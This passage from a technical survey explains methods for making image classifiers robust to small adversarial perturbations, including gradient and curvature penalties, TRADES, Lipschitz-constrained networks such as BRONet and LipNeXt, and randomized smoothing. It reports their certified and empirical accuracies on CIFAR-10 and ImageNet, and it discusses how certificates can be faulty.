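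The penalty is based on a certificate for individual images. If the predicted class leads a rival by 10, and the slope of that lead is at most 5 everywhere within a distance of 3 of the image, the rival can't overtake it within a distance of 10/5, or 2. If the slope bound held only within a distance of 1, the certificate would cover only that distance. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the distance over which bounding the slope gives the largest certificate. For networks with one hidden layer, these local certificates were up to eight times as large as those from a global Lipschitz bound. They argue that a global constant is a poor measure because an ideal classifier's scores would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes.

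They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and compared their penalty with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty increased both the certified radius and the l2 change an attack needed, with similar or better accuracy. For example, one handwritten 1 had to change by 2.6 before the network misclassified it, compared with 1.2 for weight decay and 1.1 for dropout. After the change of 2.6, the digit was partway between a 1 and an 8.

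This is good evidence that reducing the gradient makes a network more robust. The true distance to the boundary is at least the certified radius and at most the distance an attack needs, and both bounds increased. The result was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the certificates were not reliably better. In a test on German traffic signs, dropout gave higher accuracy, and fooling the network took attacks of similar size.

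The evidence for deep networks is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made the change required to fool a 32-layer residual network two to three times as large, and slightly reduced the network's accuracy. But Hein and Andriushchenko had no certificates for deep networks, and their attack relied on a linear approximation, so a stronger attack might have found smaller changes.

All gradient penalties of this kind are weak in that they act only at the training images. A gradient can be small at an image and large a short distance away, as in Goodfellow's staircase of steep ramps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness. They note that earlier gradient penalties either had not produced much robustness on complex datasets or had not been thoroughly tested.

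### Penalties on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training networks on attacked images made the curvature of the loss around test images much lower. To find out whether low curvature caused the networks' robustness or was a by-product, they penalised curvature directly, without training on attacked images.

The curvature of the loss in every direction is given by the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image. Computing it for every training image would be too expensive. Their method, CURE, therefore compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away:

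$$|\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)|^2.$$

The direction z follows the signs of the gradient because researchers had already found that the loss curves strongly along the gradient. The step needs a finite length because the scores of a ReLU network are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even where the slope changes a great deal between neighbouring pieces.

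They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 with this penalty for 20 passes through the training data. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% under attack and 79.4% on clean images. On SVHN, with changes of up to 12 levels and a ten-step attack, CURE raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

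Gradient masking does not seem to explain the improvement. On a larger network, accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 20. An attack that does not use gradients was less successful, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise departures from a straight line over the whole permitted region. They define

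$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta}\,|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|,$$

where δ ranges over all permitted changes. This is the largest error that a linear forecast of the loss can make. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(x).$$

An attack can increase the loss only if the gradient is large enough or the loss departs from its linear approximation. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both. Each penalty has an adjustable weight, and setting the gradient penalty's weight to zero leaves only the penalty on nonlinearity.

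They retrained several kinds of CIFAR-10 network with the same design and tested them with changes of up to 8 levels. Their strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under a weak attack | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
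| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

TRADES penalises changes in the scores around each image. In the retest, the CURE network kept 45.43% accuracy under a stronger attack than the one in the original paper, which supports the claim that CURE produces real robustness. Adversarial training did best under the weak attack but lost eight points under the strongest, while LLR lost about three.

On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, Qin and colleagues reached 47.0% robust accuracy with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training. LLR needed only two gradient steps per training image instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. They tested only 1,000 images and did not use the attack on every wrong class, which would have been too slow with 1,000 classes. At 16 levels, robust accuracy was 6.1% with LLR and 6.3% with adversarial training, and LLR's clean accuracy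 was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues point out that changes of this size are visible and seem to add parts of other objects to the picture.

### Why low curvature can help both attacker and defender

Curvature determines how well a gradient step works, but the distance to the boundary also depends on how steep the function is. The experimental results therefore need not conflict with the theorems on random networks, where low curvature guarantees that a gradient step reaches the boundary, or with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

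Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a formula that includes both. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, the gradient has length g, and the highest curvature is ν. If a quadratic function describes the loss accurately, the smallest change that alters the label has an l2 length of at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

This is the exact length if the gradient points in the direction of highest curvature. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the distance is 0.17 when ν = 24 and 0.33 when ν = 3, and it approaches 0.5 as ν approaches zero. Reducing the curvature moves the boundary away because the loss rises more slowly along the attacker's path. But the distance can't exceed c/g. If g is 10 instead of 1, the boundary is at most 0.05 away even when the loss is linear.

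The limit c/g has the same form as the forecast distance in the gradient-step condition. The theorems on random networks show that the score is small relative to its gradient, and their proofs rely on low curvature to show that the forecast is right. The training experiments start from networks with high curvature, so reducing the curvature can increase robustness until the gradient becomes the limiting factor.

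Lower curvature also leaves fewer adversarial examples that a simple attack misses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning on attacked images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 4 levels. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 38.0% under a single gradient step and 0.2% under 20 steps, so the single-step attack missed many adversarial examples that the 20-step attack found. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The single-step attack was now nearly as effective as the 20-step attack, but both succeeded less often than before.

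This matters during training because a network can otherwise become resistant only to the attack it trains on. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training with one or two gradient steps, the networks had about 84% accuracy on clean images but 0.0% under the strongest attack. The loss had become so jagged near the training images that an attack with so few steps could not find the adversarial examples. With four steps, the error γ of the linear forecast was about a hundred times smaller, and robust accuracy was 45.9%.

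They then trained a network with the nonlinearity penalty alone, again using two gradient steps. It reached 44.5% under the strongest attack. This is one of the most informative comparisons because both methods used two steps to search around each image, and the main difference was whether they searched for points where the loss was high or points where it was nonlinear.

Even so, the experiment does not isolate the curvature of the scores, because the curvature of the loss also depends on how steep the scores are. Suppose the correct class's margin is a linear function with slope W, and its probability at some image is 0.8. The margin there is 1.39, so the boundary is 1.39/W away, and the curvature of the loss is 0.16W². Increasing W from 1 to 100 raises the curvature from 0.16 to 1,600 and reduces the distance to the boundary from 1.39 to 0.014. The scores have β = 0 in both cases, but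 a penalty on the curvature of the loss strongly favours the more robust classifier, with W = 1.

Qin and colleagues prove a more general version of this relation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the change in the loss predicted by the gradient is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,\bigl(\gamma(x)+e\bigr)},$$

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If p is not too small and e is negligible, making the loss more linear also makes its gradient smaller. CURE and the nonlinearity penalty therefore show that a smoother loss makes networks robust, but they can't show that less curved scores would do so if the scores stayed equally steep.

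Networks with lower curvature don't always have smaller gradients. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) compares the average gradient and curvature of several 11-layer networks (VGG-11) on SVHN.

| Training method | Average gradient length | Average curvature | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.87 | 158.29 | 96.01% |
| Low-curvature | 4.04 | 83.34 | 95.61% |
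| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 57.52 | 96.03% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 2.02 | 25.54 | 96.23% |
| Adversarial training | 1.25 | 27.64 | 96.37% |

The low-curvature method almost halved the curvature but increased the average gradient by 41%. A gradient penalty alone reduced the curvature even more. Experimenters therefore have to report both the gradient and the curvature before they can credit either one with an improvement in robustness. These measurements don't show which network is hardest to attack, because that also depends on the margins.

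### Smooth activation functions

A network can also become smoother in the sense of having more derivatives. The softplus function,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x}),$$

rounds off the corner of a ReLU neuron. Its slope is never greater than 1, the same limit as for ReLU, and it differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/α. With a large enough α, one can therefore replace every ReLU in a fragile network and change its scores as little as one likes. The new network has derivatives of every order and practically the same adversarial examples.

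Smooth activations can still help during adversarial training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that replacing ReLU with smooth approximations raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3%, and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, without extra computation. They argue that ReLU's corner weakens adversarial training, and that smooth functions help it find harder adversarial examples and compute better weight updates.

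The comparison changed only the activation function, so it isolates that function's effect under adversarial training. It does not show that smooth activations protect a network trained in the standard way.

The benefit also depends on the training method. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with a 40-layer network, switching from ReLU to softplus raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79% under the strongest attack. With TRADES, the same switch lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 50.84% to 50.53%.

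### Scores that stay stable around the data

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attack can find around each training image:

$$\max_{x'}\,\ell(F(x'),y),$$

where y is the correct label and x′ is any image within the permitted radius. It does not mention smoothness, but a network that gives every x′ a high probability of the correct class must have fairly stable scores there.

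TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, penalises instability explicitly. The paper divides robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie too close to the boundary. The training objective has a term for each:

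$$\ell(F(x),y)+\lambda\max_{x'}D(F(x),F(x')).$$

Here D measures how much the class probabilities at x′ differ from those at x. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. Unlike a gradient penalty, this term covers the whole region around the image, to the extent that the attack used in training can search it.

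Yang and colleagues compared such methods by measuring local Lipschitz constants as well as accuracy. For each test image, they used ten gradient steps to search for a nearby image that maximised the total change in the scores divided by the l∞ change in the image. They then averaged this ratio over the test set. The attack used ten steps of PGD and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and about 1 level on Restricted ImageNet.

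| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-10 local constant | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet attacked | Restricted ImageNet local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 93.4% | 52.6% | 4,796 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
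| TRADES, λ = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
| TRADES, λ = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 | 90.8% | 82.3% | 397 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

Networks with smaller local Lipschitz constants were generally more robust. UCSD ML concludes that very high Lipschitz constants imply vulnerability and that reducing them is as important as training on adversarial examples.

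The table does not support such a strong conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and adversarial training produced similar constants (28.5 and 26.2), but robust accuracy was 21.3% with the gradient penalty and 43.5% with adversarial training. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained with the gradient penalty was more than twice as smooth as the one trained with TRADES at λ = 1, yet its robust accuracy was 18 percentage points lower.

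This may be because the measurement leaves out the margin. If the gradient penalty made the scores flatter but also reduced the margin between competing classes, the smaller constant would give little protection. The measured constants are also only lower bounds, because the search may have missed steeper places. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the training methods differ in many ways besides smoothness.

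Varying λ within TRADES is a more controlled test. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 6 halved the local constant and increased robust accuracy by five points. But for the smaller of two networks on MNIST, the same change reduced the constant from 9.7 to 2.9 and lowered both robust accuracy, from 96.6% to 93.7%, and clean accuracy, from 99.3% to 97.5%. Beyond some point, extra smoothness prevents the network from fitting the data.

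With LLR, Yang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 22.1% on CIFAR-10, while Qin and colleagues reported more than 51% under a stronger attack with the same radius. Yang and colleagues' network had a higher clean accuracy (91.4% versus 86.8%), so their penalty may have been weaker. Knowing which penalty was used is evidently not enough to predict how robust a network will be.

Robustness that a network acquires on its training images often doesn't extend to new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.5% robust accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images. Yang and colleagues found that adding dropout sometimes helped. With TRADES at λ = 6, dropout reduced the gap between training and test robustness from 43 to 26 points, lowered the local constant from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With adversarial training, dropout raised the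 constant slightly and hardly changed robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, all the more robust networks in the table also had lower clean accuracy. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) proves that some trade-off between smoothness and average loss is unavoidable. Any function that achieves a given average loss must have a Lipschitz constant above a limit that depends only on the loss function and the data. But a low loss may require high confidence as well as correct labels. If the classes are far enough apart, the score built from distances labels every input correctly with a moderate Lipschitz constant, so this theorem doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute it to current training methods, especially their failure to generalise to new images.

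### Robust accuracy in later work

The robust accuracies above come from experiments published between 2018 and 2020, and later networks have done much better on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with the scale of training. They reached 74% robust accuracy and predicted from the trend that it would level off near 90%. If they are right, scaling up the same training methods will make adversarial examples much rarer but will not eliminate them.

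The highest ImageNet accuracy under attack in these experiments is 58.6%, which Xie and colleagues achieved with EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network than ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was 82.2%. They combined smooth activations with adversarial training and a larger network, so the 58.6% doesn't measure the effect of smoothness alone.

All these percentages depend on the attacks the researchers used. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training can only approximate the worst change to each image, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the loss it minimises.

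## Networks built to satisfy a Lipschitz bound

Building networks with a known, small Lipschitz constant L directly tests whether smoothness prevents adversarial examples. Penalties in the training objective make a network less steep around its training images but don't guarantee this for new ones. A designer who knows L in advance can calculate a certified radius for any image from a single run of the network, by dividing the margin by √2 L. The best of these networks correctly classify about 80% of CIFAR-10 test images and about 40% of ImageNet images while provably keeping the label within a small l2 distance.

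### Layers that preserve length

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave a useless bound for AlexNet, partly because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Orthogonal weights avoid this problem because they treat every direction alike. A square matrix W is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, where I is the identity matrix. Luo and colleagues give the short proof that such a matrix preserves distances:

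$$|Wx-Wy|^2=(x-y)^\top W^\top W\,(x-y)=|x-y|^2.$$

Rotations and reflections are orthogonal. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

An ordinary training step adds a multiple of the gradient to W, after which W is usually no longer orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy:

- Add a penalty on the difference between $W^\top W$ and I to the training objective. This brings W close to an orthogonal matrix but does not strictly guarantee that L is 1.
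- Train a matrix of free parameters V and convert it into an orthogonal matrix with a formula. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. This reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a).
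- Change the training algorithm so that each step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply the current matrix by a small rotation instead of adding the gradient to it. They approximate the rotation with a few terms of a series, and after each pass through the training data they replace the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

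Making a convolution's small table of weights orthogonal doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. Lai and colleagues split the image into frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and apply their formula to each matrix. Hu and colleagues do without convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if its table has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and, if the entry is −1, flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and combines the channels with orthogonal matrices.

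### Activation functions that preserve length

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it blocks any part of an input change that reaches inactive neurons. If half of the neurons are inactive at each of ten layers, the change typically keeps only about 3% of its length. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but a network constrained to satisfy the bound cannot. Its scores therefore tend to vary much less than the bound allows, which makes its margins small.

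One hidden ReLU layer can't compute the absolute value of x, for instance, unless the product of the weight norms is at least 2. Sorting removes this difficulty. The activation function GroupSort divides the neurons into small groups and sorts the values within each group. This only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves their overall length. In groups of two, it computes the absolute value as follows:

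- Multiply x by 1/√2 and by −1/√2.
- Sort the two results in descending order, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
- Multiply these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and add them up, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both sets of weights have a spectral norm of 1. Brau and colleagues report a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the l∞ norm and doesn't automatically extend to l2, the norm usually used to certify these networks' predictions on images.

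Skip connections also restore expressive power, even with ReLU. In one design, a layer computes

$$x-\frac{2}{|W|^2}\,W^\top\max(0,\,Wx+b),$$

where |W| is the spectral norm. Wherever the slopes exist, the Jacobian of the subtracted term is a symmetric matrix that multiplies vectors by factors between 0 and 2 along its principal directions. The factors for the whole layer are therefore between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 max(0, x), which is −|x|. The general bound for skip connections, 1 plus the constant of the added function, would give 3 here.

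According to Brau and colleagues, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region that includes its edges. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier with many classes. Such proofs show that suitable networks exist, but training may not find them.

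### Training for margin

A known Lipschitz constant makes certificates easy to calculate but doesn't make them large. In Brau and colleagues' plots of the margin around a CIFAR-10 image, the ordinary ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a margin of only 0.34 gave the 1-Lipschitz network a certified radius of about 0.24. Researchers usually start with a smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which a 1-Lipschitz network can certify with a margin of 0.2.

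Researchers build such margins into the training objective. A common method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before calculating the cross-entropy. With an offset of 0.2, a lead of 0.1 counts as a deficit of 0.1, so training pushes the network to widen the lead. The method also divides all scores by an adjustable temperature. At a low temperature, a modest lead gives a probability close to 1, so training does little to enlarge it. At a high temperature, training continues to reward larger leads. Brau and colleagues note that this increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

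Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin at once, so training should not reward margins without limit. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\beta$, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. With β = 2, this factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.0025 for one with p = 0.95, so training concentrates on images with smaller margins. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with cross-entropy plus a reward for margin, and 0.284 with the new loss.

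Their theoretical argument is weaker than this experiment. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Their upper bound on this complexity is L times the average length of the inputs, divided by the required margin. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so the bound is about 140 for L = 1 and a margin of 0.2. But the complexity can never exceed 0.5 for a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound doesn't show that these networks lack capacity. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network that had enough capacity to learn random CIFAR-100 labels, although it did not have to reach any particular margin.

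### How many images the networks certify

Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. The table gives it as a percentage for BRONet (Lai and colleagues) and LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Some networks also trained on generated images.

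| Dataset | Network | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
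| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

For 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, no adversarial example exists within 0.14 of the image, assuming the program calculates the certificate correctly. This result contradicts the claim that every smooth classifier must have adversarial examples very close to its inputs, at least at this distance.

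The other 18.3% of the images consist of 7.3% that LipNeXt misclassifies even when they are unaltered and 11.0% that it classifies correctly but without a certificate at this radius. Some of those 11.0% may still be stable. At a radius of 0.42, 44.2% of the images lack a certified correct label, and the network classifies most of these correctly when they are unaltered.

On ImageNet, 58.8% of test images lack a certified correct label at 0.14. The network misclassifies 43.0% and classifies another 15.8% correctly but without a certificate, so ordinary misclassification is the larger problem.

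Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a radius of 1, which had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Both ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 1, but the one trained for the larger radius has 16 points lower clean accuracy. Because they share the same bound, the difference comes from the training settings, chiefly the much larger margin that the second network had to reach.

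Older designs show a similar trade-off. Without generated training images, a network with AOL layers that Prach and Lampert published in 2022 certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42, more than LipNeXt does, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

### Larger networks and more data

For years, Lipschitz networks gained little from additional parameters. LipNeXt benefits more from them when it has enough training data. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, with certified accuracy rising from 22.4% at 8 layers to 26.9% at 64 and no further at 128 (26.8%). The benefit of size fits the law of robustness, but that law doesn't predict these figures.

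With less data, extra parameters can reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. When they added generated pictures, the larger network's certified accuracy at 0.42 rose to 54.9%, and doubling its parameters raised it further to 55.8%.

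Brau and colleagues report that the benefit of more data diminishes, and they doubt that adding data can remain a remedy indefinitely. Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. If this means five percentage points and the trend continues, raising certified accuracy at 0.42 from 56% to 90% would take about seven doublings, or more than 100 times as many images.

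### How small the certified changes are

A certificate with an l2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value, or of one level in each of 1,296 values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the certificate does not cover a change of one level in all of them.

The gap of √d between the norms therefore makes an l2 certificate weak against l∞ attacks. The usual CIFAR-10 attack may change every value by 8 levels, which is an l2 distance of 1.74, about 12 times the smallest radius in the table and 4 times the largest. Converted to l∞, the three radii cover changes of 0.6, 1.3 and 1.9 levels. The ImageNet certificate at radius 1 covers about 0.7 levels in a photograph with 150,528 colour values. The network may resist larger l∞ changes than these, but an l2 certificate can't prove that it does.

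Even so, l2 methods are competitive for l∞ certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for l2 certificates. It also reports that earlier work achieved state-of-the-art l∞ results by simply converting l2 certificates from smoothing. This suggests strong l∞ certificates are hard to obtain by any method.

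### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a known Lipschitz bound without restricting the network inside it. The method starts with any classifier f and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image x. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image. The probability $p_A(x)$ that f gives the noisy image the label A changes gradually with x, even if f is discontinuous, because it averages over all the noisy versions of x.

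Let $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Applying this function to the probability $p_A(x)$ gives a score, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x))$, whose Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier $f$.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image x by a distance t. The noise moves with it, so noisy versions ahead of x become more likely and those behind become less likely. Among regions with the same initial probability, the one that loses the most is a half-space that extends backward from a flat edge perpendicular to the move. Along the direction of the move, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the edge starts at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. The move reduces that distance by t, which lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by t/σ, the largest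 drop possible for any region.

Now let A be the most probable label and B the runner-up. When the image moves by t, A's transformed score falls by at most t/σ and B's rises by at most t/σ. The label can't change as long as t is below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed this radius in 2019, and Brau and colleagues obtain it by treating smoothing as another way to impose a Lipschitz bound. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If $p_A$ rises to 0.99 and $p_B$ falls to 0.01, the radius increases to 1.16.

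Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so one has to estimate them by running f on many noisy copies of the image and accept a small chance that the estimate is too high. If f labels all of 1,000 copies A, then $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If f labels all of 100,000 copies A, the lower limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about 55%. A network with a built-in bound needs only one run, and its certificate doesn't depend on chance.

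The base classifier also has to classify very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a photograph with 150,528 values has a typical length of 194, about 100 times the larger of these two radii. But only a small part of that noise lies along any one direction, and that part determines the radius.

Smoothing the score increases robustness only where it changes the decision boundary, and it leaves a linear classifier's boundary in place. If that boundary is at a distance D from x, noise crosses it less than half the time, so the label at x stays the same. With two classes, $p_A = \Phi(D/\sigma)$, where Φ is the inverse of the transformation above, and the certified radius is exactly D. The fragile linear classifier with signs unrelated to the image therefore has the same adversarial examples after smoothing, although its score now has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ and derivatives of every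 order.

### When smoothing destroys accuracy

Smoothing can also move the boundary in the wrong direction. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives a two-dimensional example. The data fill two discs of radius 1, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each disc is one class. The base classifier assigns − to every point in the left disc and + to every other point in the plane, so it makes no errors on the data. But if σ is at least 1.4826, the smoothed classifier outputs + everywhere and misclassifies half of the data.

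This happens because most of the noisy copies of a point in the left disc fall outside the disc, where the base classifier outputs +. The centre of the disc is the point most likely to keep its label, and its noisy copies stay inside with probability $1-e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$. This probability falls below one half when σ exceeds 0.85, so the smoothed classifier fails at smaller noise levels than the one Głuch and Urbanke state.

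A classifier can be both robust and accurate on the data in this example. The discs are 2 apart, so a straight boundary midway between them classifies every point correctly, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes a point's label. Smoothing leaves that boundary in place at any noise level. The base classifier in the example is just as accurate on the data, but its boundary runs along the edge of the left disc. The smoothed classifier's accuracy therefore depends on the labels the base classifier assigns far from the data, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

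One could instead count only noisy versions that resemble real data, by weighting each point by how common it is. This fixes the example with two discs, but Głuch and Urbanke construct another example where it fails. One class consists of a dense cluster surrounded by an enormous number of sparse clusters. The base classifier misclassifies only the dense cluster, which holds at most a fraction $e^{-0.01d}$ of the data in d dimensions. Each sparse cluster is closer to the dense cluster than to the other sparse ones, so smoothing gives the dense cluster's wrong labels more weight than the correct labels. In 1,000 dimensions, this raises the error rate from at most 0.005% to at least 25%.

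Głuch and Urbanke propose a method that limits such damage. It divides the space into random cells at most ε wide, so no cell contains data from both classes if the classes are at least ε apart. Each cell gets the label that the base classifier most often assigns to the data in it. A cell gets the wrong label only if the base classifier misclassifies at least half of the data in that cell, so the error rate at most doubles. Points near a cell wall are not robust, and in high dimensions most points are near a wall unless the attacker's radius is very small. In their main theorem, the guaranteed radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

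### Faulty certificates

A certificate can be wrong if the program that calculates it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who wrote a certifier and formally proved it correct. In the process, they found exploitable errors in the standard program for GloRo, an earlier type of certified network. In one demonstration, that program certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance. The theorem behind the certificate was correct, but the program did not meet its conditions.

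Brau and colleagues also point to a more general risk in the power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W^\top W$, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most, and measures the stretch. If W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, its spectral norm is 2, but successive estimates starting from the vector (0.1, 1) are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. Stopping at the first estimate would give a radius almost twice as large as the correct one. Other methods approach the norm from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small, which is safe.

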